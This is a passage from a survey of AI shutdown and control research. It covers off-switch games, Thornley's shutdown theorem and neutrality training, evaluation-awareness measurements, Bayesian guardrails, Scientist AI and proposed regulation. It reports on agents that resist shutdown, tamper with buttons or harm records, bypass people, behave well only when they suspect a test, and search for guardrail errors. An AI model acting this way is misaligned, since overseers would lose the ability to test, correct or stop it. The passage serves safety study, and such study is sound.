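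Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. If the compensation after a press were the average over both results of the toss, the arm would be worth (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5, which is still more than watching. The compensation would instead have to be what the agent would have got without a press given that the coin had landed tails, which is 0. The arm would then be worth 5, the same as watching. This does not help with the machinery, because the agent would still be fully compensated for whatever it lost from a press.

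All of this also assumes that someone can define S. An agent constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every machine at once, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Interruptions during learning

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the narrower problem of interrupting a robot while it is learning. People may occasionally need to force it to do something else, and if these interruptions reduce its reward, it might learn to avoid them. An agent that does not learn to avoid them is called safely interruptible. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises their finding that, with some limits on how often people interrupt, agents that use off-policy methods still learn the policy that would be best if nobody interfered.

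An off-policy method values an action by what the agent could achieve afterwards if it acted as well as possible, even if it then does something else. An on-policy method values the action by what the agent actually does next. Suppose a robot can sort parcels indoors for a total reward of 0.7, or go out to the yard, where loading a van earns 1. Half the time, somebody stops it in the yard and sends it back with nothing. SARSA, an on-policy method, learns that going out earns 0.5 on average, so the robot stays indoors, where nobody stops it. Q-learning, an off-policy method, learns to value going out at 1, the reward for the best action available in the yard, so the robot keeps going out.

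Safe interruptibility therefore prevents one way an agent could learn to avoid people. It protects much less against an agent that plans with a world-model, because such an agent could predict that a permanent shutdown would end its rewards even if it had never been interrupted.

### Waiting for a person to decide

Unlike the agents described so far, a robot in an assistance game can gain from a person's decision to press the button, just as the gardening robot gained by asking before it cut down the tree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out when this gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown.

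In their off-switch game, a robot has a plan that is worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act at once, bypassing her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead.

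Suppose the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −6 if it is bad, and the robot is 60 per cent sure that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. If she always decides correctly, she stops a bad plan, which is then worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Δ is 2.4. With a perfectly rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

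Waiting benefits the robot only because her decision is connected to the value of the plan. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth half of 3.6, and the robot would do better to act.

People make mistakes, and a confident robot will defer to a person only if she makes few. The table gives the robot's payoffs in the same example, assuming that she is equally likely to misjudge a good plan and a bad one.

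| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6 | 6 | 28.6% |
| 95% | 9.2 | 9.5 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which she errs less often when more is at stake. The probability that she approves a plan is 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β makes her less reliable. With β = 4, she stops the good plan about 8 per cent of the time and approves the bad one about 18 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 5.1 to the robot that is 60 per cent sure, so it waits. For the robot that is 95 per cent sure, waiting is worth 8.7 and acting is worth 9.2, so it acts.

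They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) measures how steeply her probability of approval rises with the plan's value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot waits only if its uncertainty and her good judgement together outweigh that loss.

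Sometimes a robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off-switch. But a robot with unjustified confidence would treat an adult the same way. Making every robot very uncertain would not solve this, because the robots would ask about everything and achieve little. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes this trade-off. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

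Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty about the goal as a complete answer. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to complain if it does anything alarming. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain about what satisfies people but never questions the goal of satisfaction itself, which the designers were wrong to choose. A robot with other ways to learn about U could also disable the switch, gather the information itself and decide alone, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

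### When the machine has private information

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and show that an AI may then do best to act without giving the person a chance to switch it off, even if she is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

In their example, an AI has obtained code to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

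| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. They do best if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Part of the improvement arises because, if she knows how the AI behaves, she can infer from a request for permission that the code is modern.

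Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the AI knows, it can always defer without loss. If the AI knows everything she knows, it never needs to. One might expect that informing the person better would always lead to more deference, but a variant with three versions of the operating system shows otherwise:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
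| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to wait whichever code it has, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always waiting would yield 7/6, but the AI can get 4/3 by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. So the AI asks her less often when she knows more. Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less.

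Communication helps fully only if it is unrestricted. In the original file game, if the AI could tell her the type of code, it could always wait, and the payoff would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the AI can choose from makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. They also consider a person who ignores what she could learn from the AI's decision to wait. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so the AI may have a reason to keep her less informed.

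In these games, the AI bypasses the person for her own good. An outside observer could not easily distinguish this from an AI that bypasses people for its own ends, so resistance to shutdown is a less reliable warning sign. The games have only one round, and asking the person has no downside in them. If it did, the AI would have another reason not to wait.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to interference

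The philosopher Elliott Thornley used decision theory to study the problem in 2024. He asked for agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley's first theorem, as set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely.

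Suppose the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and a 10 per cent chance if the agent interferes. If the button is pressed, the run is short and the agent can collect 1 coin; otherwise the run is long and it can collect 4. Leaving the button alone yields 2.5 coins on average, while interfering yields 3.7. An agent that maximises coins therefore interferes, and would pay up to 1.2 coins to do so.

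Thornley's theorem does not require the agent to maximise anything. It makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- Shifting probability between prospects that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
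- It plans by predicting what it will choose later.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

An agent can leave the shutdown button alone only if it has no preference between being shut down and staying on. That is hard to arrange for an agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Exact indifference ends as soon as either prospect improves slightly.

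Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request from people is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that takes this into account may come to prefer shutdown, as the robot in the off-switch game does. An agent that respects people's wishes would also violate the theorem's last assumption, since it would care whether it had tampered with the button after they asked it to stop. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if agents would otherwise ignore emphatic warnings of catastrophe, which nobody has shown.

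This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction about future agents, but a less convincing reason to do without a solution, because people would most need an off-switch if training had failed to make the agent care about their wishes.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent may prefer one trajectory, or run of events, to another only if both are the same length. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". In the coin example, the agent prefers 4 coins to 3 in a long run, but has no preference between 4 coins in a long run and 1 in a short run.

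The agent must lack a preference between runs of different lengths without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 4, and between that long run and a short run with no coins, it would also have to be indifferent between the two short runs, even though only one has a coin. Because the agent has no ranking across lengths, improving one of the runs does not create a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It studies an assistance game in which the robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the robot's task.

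Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in 2026, which Thorstad describes. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could extend a run by stepping on a button. The team scored each policy on two measures:

Usefulness = the sum over all lengths l of Pr(l) · (expected coins in runs of length l) / (the most coins a policy could expect in l steps)

Neutrality = − the sum over all lengths l of Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

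Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects as many coins as possible for each length. Neutrality is highest when all lengths are equally likely. Suppose a run lasts two steps with 1 coin in reach, or five steps with 2 coins in reach if the agent presses the button:

| Policy | Usefulness | Neutrality | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always extends the run and collects both coins | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Extends it 90% of the time and collects all it can | 1 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
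| Extends it half the time and collects all it can | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Extends it half the time but misses one coin in long runs | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The training reward, DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), gives less reward for run lengths that the agent keeps repeating. In a simplified version, an agent plays twice without remembering the first run. Its reward for each run is the share of the available coins that it collects, halved on the second run if it repeats the length. Always choosing the same length earns at most 1.5 in total, while choosing between two lengths at random with equal probability earns up to 1.75 on average, so training favours the random choice.

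According to Thorstad, the agents trained with DReST came close to the highest possible usefulness and neutrality in these grids.

The usefulness measure also gives an agent a reason not to spend anything on resisting shutdown. In the earlier example, with 1 coin in a short run and 4 in a long one, suppose that interfering with the button costs half a coin. An agent that maximises coins still interferes, because it expects 3.2 coins instead of 2.5. But its usefulness would fall from 1 to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.5/4, or about 0.84, because in a run of either length it would collect half a coin less than if it had left the button alone.

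### The price of neutrality

Thorstad's main objection is that the proposal gives up a lot of value, which he calls a "high safety tax". He compares a useful and neutral agent to someone who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent collects as many coins as it can for each possible length of the run but ignores its ability to make the run longer.

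If the long run in the table offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 on average and the ordinary agent 100. With two possible lengths, a neutral agent always collects, on average, at least half of the best possible total. With ten equally likely lengths and almost all of the coins in the longest run, it would collect only about 10 per cent. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, which the expected number of coins captures better.

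An agent that runs a hospital's computers should replace a failing power supply, even though this prolongs its own operation. An agent that was perfectly neutral about how long it runs would have no preference for doing so. Designers would therefore have to separate the kinds of shutdown the agent should be neutral about from the failures it should prevent.

The opposite worry is that neutrality may protect too little. In the grids, stepping on the button postpones the end of the run, and a perfectly neutral agent does this half the time, which would do little to reassure an operator who wanted to switch it off. The usefulness measure discourages interference only if the agent collects fewer coins in a run of a given length by interfering. If an agent could block a shutdown without losing coins, or while gaining a few, the measure would not discourage it.

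Thornley also co-authored the ShutdownMod tests, but Biyani and colleagues used existing language models and did not compare them with versions trained to be neutral. The tests therefore measure the problem he wants to solve, but do not show whether his solution would work in agents that write software or run a business.

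## Can harm be ruled out before an agent acts?

Tests such as ShutdownMod show what an agent does when people have arranged an opportunity for it to misbehave. Developers would like to use such tests to find dangers before anyone relies on the agent, but an agent could behave better in a test if it notices that it is being tested. Another safeguard is to have a separate program predict how much harm each proposed action would do, and block the action if the risk is too high.

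### Why a good test result may prove little

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that no test of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent can be both safe and informative. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. To find out whether it would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real chance to escape, and it might take that chance. If the chance is fake and the agent realises this, it has a reason to behave well until people deploy it.

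In a 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen said he expected that testers could trick agents into believing a simulation was real until some agent saw through it. He said that hundreds of papers over several years might show that the method works on the best agents of the day, and that these papers would predictably be irrelevant to agents that can recognise a test.

An agent may behave well in a test merely because it suspects that it is being tested. Suppose that honest work gives it a reward of 0.6, and that an attempt to seize control would give it a reward of 1 with a 90 per cent chance of success, but nothing if the attempt failed or the situation was a test. If t is the probability that the agent gives to being in a test, the expected reward from an attempt is 0.9 × (1 − t), so the agent makes one only if t is below a third. An agent that considers a test moderately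 likely will therefore behave well, and the testers will learn little about what it would do if it were sure that it was not being tested. The same doubt would restrain it after deployment, but only until it found evidence that no tester could have faked.

The argument depends on the planning horizon. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, maximises only the reward of the current episode, so it gains nothing by behaving well in one episode to be trusted in a later one.

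### How well models recognise tests

Several teams have measured whether language models can distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each record and answers up to five questions, such as whether a user or an evaluator was likely to receive the output. Its score for a record is the share of its answers that point to a test.

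They summarised the results with AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model did best. Google's models, for example, went from 0.76 to 0.87, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

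Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Joe Needham's team measured scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents using tools. The two teams' results are not directly comparable because they used different records and questions. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so they chose the questions separately for each model.

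They also found that models judge whether a conversation is a test partly by its writing style. Every model they used as a judge rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real conversations with other models. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none. The effect remained when the team had another model rewrite up to the last nine messages in a conversation. This matters to testers who hope to disguise a test by starting from a real conversation and regenerating its ending.

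These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly. They do not show that a model considers the possibility of a test while it works, or acts on its suspicions. The question itself may suggest that possibility to the model, and a model might also lie about what it has noticed. The real records came from public sources and may differ from the traffic that any one company's model receives.

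Some evidence suggests that models sometimes suspect a test without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention such suspicions less than 1 per cent of the time, but they may still have them.

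Researchers can look for these unspoken suspicions in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier reading the activations distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that the smallest models react mainly to a few telltale phrases, while models approaching 12 billion parameters reason more about the situation and remember more of the benchmarks. Testers can easily remove telltale phrases, but it is much harder to make the whole situation plausible.

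Recognising a test also affects a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the activations associated with awareness of a test, which changed the models' behaviour on safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects a penalty, or worse because it concludes that nobody in a simulation can come to harm. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

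A model might be able to tell training from use even when the text it reads is realistic. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI designs, altered the activations of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a passage. The models could easily identify which sentence the team had disturbed, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a technique of switching off parts of a network that developers have used during training. Dropout might therefore signal to a model that it is being trained, regardless of the text. The experiment does not show that any model uses such a signal to decide how to behave.

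No current model recognises tests perfectly, and the measurements do not establish that any model has the long-term goals that would make it hide. They do support the premise that models will become harder for testers to fool as they improve.

### A predictor with a veto

A guardrail can block an agent's actions without tricking the agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimate has to be cautious because nobody knows the true probability.

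They compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence, when one theory is correct but nobody knows which. An average of their forecasts of harm could be much too low if the expert with the correct theory is in the minority. The highest forecast can't be too low, but it may come from an expert whose theory is barely credible. The guardrail therefore looks for a world-model that is both alarming and plausible. Pessimism about world-models works on the same principle, but it is built into the agent, whereas the guardrail is a separate program that judges an agent of any design.

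The simpler of their two rules applies when each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let w be a world-model's current weight and h the probability of harm it assigns to the proposed action. The guardrail finds the model with the largest product w × h and uses that model's h as its estimate. The table gives an example.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
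| Weight w | 0.745 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Probability of harm h | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| w × h | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.0045 |

Model B has the largest product, so the cautious rule gives an estimate of 10 per cent. The weighted average of the three forecasts is 3.7 per cent. A guardrail with a threshold of 5 per cent would therefore block the action if it used the cautious rule and allow it if it used the average.

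Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. With independent observations, the true model eventually has the highest weight and keeps it. The chosen model's product of weight and h is at least as large as the true model's. Since its weight is no larger, its h must be at least as large. The theorem assumes that the true model is on the list, has a prior weight above zero and is distinct from every other model. It does not establish how much data is enough.

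An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. In this case, the guardrail keeps the world-models that pass the cautious imitator's plausibility test and takes the highest h among them. Lowering the test's threshold α admits less probable models. In the example, the estimate is 10 per cent when α is 0.1, but 90 per cent when α is 0.001, because the guardrail then also keeps model C.

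If p is the true model's prior weight and α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low, at any step and for any action. Unlike the guarantee for independent data, this one holds from the start, but it requires a very small α. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure, α must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³, and a great many alarming models may then count as plausible.

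The paper also proves a bound that does not use the plausible set. This bound is the largest product w × h divided by δ × p. For δ = 0.01 and p = 1/1,000, the division multiplies the product by 100,000, so the bound on the probability in the example is 2,500, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known list of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features raise the average payout. The agent starts by considering all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally likely. It can pull a lever up to 25 times. If a single payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous.

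They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. For comparison, one guardrail was given the true probability of an explosion. It almost eliminated explosions when the threshold was low, but explosions were common when the threshold was 10 per cent per pull. With a 10 per cent risk on each pull, 25 pulls lead to an explosion about 93 per cent of the time. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over the whole episode, the threshold would have to be about 0.04 per cent per pull. Even a guardrail that knows the true risk therefore needs a threshold that allows for the number of actions.

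When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few levers and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary weighted average, though in some settings it had both lower reward and more explosions. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as conservative as the one for dependent data with a low α.

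The theorem guarantees 99 per cent reliability in this game only if α is below about 0.00001. At larger values, the estimates still overstated the risk more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for levers with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually produced underestimates. A guardrail can therefore be reliable overall and still underestimate the risk of the actions that matter most.

### What the guardrail needs

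The guardrail has to learn about harm from records of harm, which raises the same problem as the box and the camera. One world-model predicts the label "harm" when harm has occurred, while another predicts it when the recording system registers harm. Ordinary data cannot distinguish the two models, but an agent that disabled the recording system would produce evidence for the second.

With a cautious setting, meaning a small enough α, both models very probably stay in the plausible set until the records first fail. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the first model counts tampering as harm, which designers still have to ensure.

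Bengio and colleagues list six problems they have not solved. The guardrail may be so cautious that the agent can do nothing useful. Computing the weights exactly is infeasible, and so is searching all the models for a cautious one each time the agent acts. A complete model of the world is too large to handle, so the guardrail would have to work with partial explanations. Someone must turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event that can be assigned a probability. A neural network that estimates these quantities will make errors, and the agent may learn to find them.

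The last problem is especially serious because the agent is searching for plans that the guardrail will approve. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. An agent that considered ten million harmful plans would find about ten that the guardrail approves. If those plans brought the most reward, the agent would choose one of them. A low average error rate therefore gives little protection against an agent that can search through many plans.

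### A predictor without goals

A predictor could itself become dangerous if it had goals and chose its answers to further them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system meant to avoid this, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks every action another AI proposes. The paper acknowledges that such a guardrail might not guarantee safety, especially if the agent hid its goals, and suggests that stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent's own design.

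Bengio founded LawZero the same year to develop the idea. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed argument for the safety of this approach.

The design changes both the data and the training. An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people have written, including their lies, threats and wishes to survive. LawZero would first rewrite the data to separate facts from statements about them. If a company announces that its product is safe, the data record only that the company made the announcement on a certain date. The predictor must then estimate the probability that the product is safe, which is one possible explanation for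 the announcement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text mentioning bad behaviour makes models more likely to reproduce it.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. Suppose a predictor forecasts whether a bank will fail. Publishing a forecast of failure might cause the failure, and publishing a forecast of survival might prevent it. If developers kept whichever version was most accurate after publication, they would favour versions that made their own forecasts come true. LawZero's predictor would train on a fixed set of data, and developers would choose between versions using only those data. They could add later events to the data for a future training run, but those events could not count in favour of the version whose forecast had caused them.

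The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Before an answer is released, a separate, openly written program uses these forecasts to compare the odds of harm if the predictor answers with the odds if it doesn't. The program withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

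probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped into bands by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, for example, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most R × C, or one in a billion.

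They expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to help a seriously harmful plan along, calling one dangerous step after another safe. If a plan had 40 such steps and a random predictor independently misjudged each with probability 1/10, only one predictor in 10⁴⁰ would misjudge them all. They expect C to be moderate because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

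Neither number has been measured, and the errors might not be independent. A single internal mechanism that systematically underrated one kind of harm could cause all 40 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden optimiser inside the network would either show up in the system's explanations of its forecasts or worsen its performance on the training objective. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that nobody has yet solved how to extract everything a model knows. The theorem makes the safety case easier to examine, but most of the dispute is now about R and C.

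The case also covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. Even a perfectly honest predictor might underestimate a danger if its data contain too little about it. The paper also states what the rewriting of the data must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

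LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, goes further by quoting a LawZero director who calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. The theorem does not support this claim, because a guardrail has to withstand an agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes, and the safety case does not cover adversarial queries.

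*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises two objections to the 2025 proposal. It proves, under its assumptions, that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt meant for a more powerful model. It also points out that the proposal requires the guardrail to be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. People who had a trustworthy system of equal ability and similar cost would have little reason to use the untrusted agent.

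The theorem applies most directly to filters that read prompts, whereas the proposed guardrail would assess the agent's actions. The second objection is harder to answer. A company might reply that its agent finds useful plans that a predictor could check but would not have found. That is plausible for mathematical proofs, which are often easier to check than to find, but less plausible for a plan whose dangers depend on how millions of people will react.

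*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several. If an agent proposed a software patch, for instance, the predictor would estimate the patch's benefits and harms, and other controls that did not share the predictor's weaknesses would also check the patch. This more modest use of the idea does not require the predictor to catch everything.

LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions, and it now has the money for a larger attempt. In September 2026, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, partly for computing equipment (LawZero, 2026).

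### Rules for agents that nobody can test

If people can neither test an agent nor reliably predict its actions, they can still decline to build it, as Cohen and colleagues recommend in *Science*. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, quotes their central proposal: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs [long-term planning agents]". Cohen and colleagues also call for mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents.

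A regulator would have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" without letting them try to escape. In the podcast interview, Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to take over human infrastructure, then estimating the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. He said the number of calculations used in training is a crude measure, but it can be checked before the agent exists. Systems below a set limit would be exempt.

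Cohen would also exempt systems that only imitate people, however well. A good imitator may need superhuman abilities to predict exactly how a person would finish an essay, but the essay it produces is only as good as the person's. He accepted that someone might retrain an imitator to use those abilities for another purpose, so the exemption would have to end when a developer began training it towards a long-term goal.

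The laws in force in 2026 require much less. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law forbids companies to build agents that nobody can test safely.

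An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for certain catastrophes, such as cyberattacks that caused half a billion dollars of damage. Cohen supported it but said it was not really about losing control of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Companies' commitments rely heavily on testing. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, and cite the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. For the agents that the *Science* article describes, evaluations would be least reliable when they were most needed. A company can also rewrite its framework, whereas a law would bind both the company and its competitors.

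### Objections to a ban

Cohen admits that a ban would stop some harmless and valuable agents. He said that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make or recognise them. He hopes that research will narrow the ban, but thinks it would be too risky to wait for it. How convincing this is depends on how likely long-term planning agents are to be dangerous, which Cohen and his critics disagree about.

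Cohen argues that advanced reinforcement-learning agents will be good at maximising reward, and that maximising reward requires removing threats to it. He complains that many academics dismiss the danger as speculation without finding fault in either step. Some critics do this, but Turner disputes the first step, arguing that training an agent with reward need not make it pursue reward. Legislators who found Turner convincing would have less reason to ban a whole class of agents, though other unintended goals could still be dangerous.

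The definition may also miss some of the agents it is meant to cover. It applies to algorithms designed to prefer plans that serve a long-term goal. A language model trained on many short tasks isn't designed this way, but it might acquire long-term goals anyway. Cohen described the language models of 2024 as a hybrid, technically reinforcement learners but capable mainly because they imitate people. As developers add more reinforcement learning, a court would have to decide when the hybrid had become a long-term planning agent.

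Limits on the amount of computation used in training have a similar weakness. As algorithms improve, developers can achieve the same ability with less computation, so a fixed limit becomes too lenient. Developers can also make an agent more capable by letting it compute for longer while it works, which a limit on training would not count. *Position* (2025) proposes that governments regulate agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. This would track an agent's behaviour more closely, but regulators could observe that behaviour only once the agent exists.

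A ban in one country might move the work elsewhere. To prevent this, Cohen proposes restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or signing treaties and verifying that everyone complies. Inspectors would need to see what large computing centres were running, which could expose commercial and military secrets, and a country that was ahead would give up its lead. If a full ban proves politically impossible, Cohen would accept export controls on hardware and a duty on large companies to disclose their safety tests as interim steps. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*, Bengio now wants a broader halt, and is asking companies, governments and the laboratories' own employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems.
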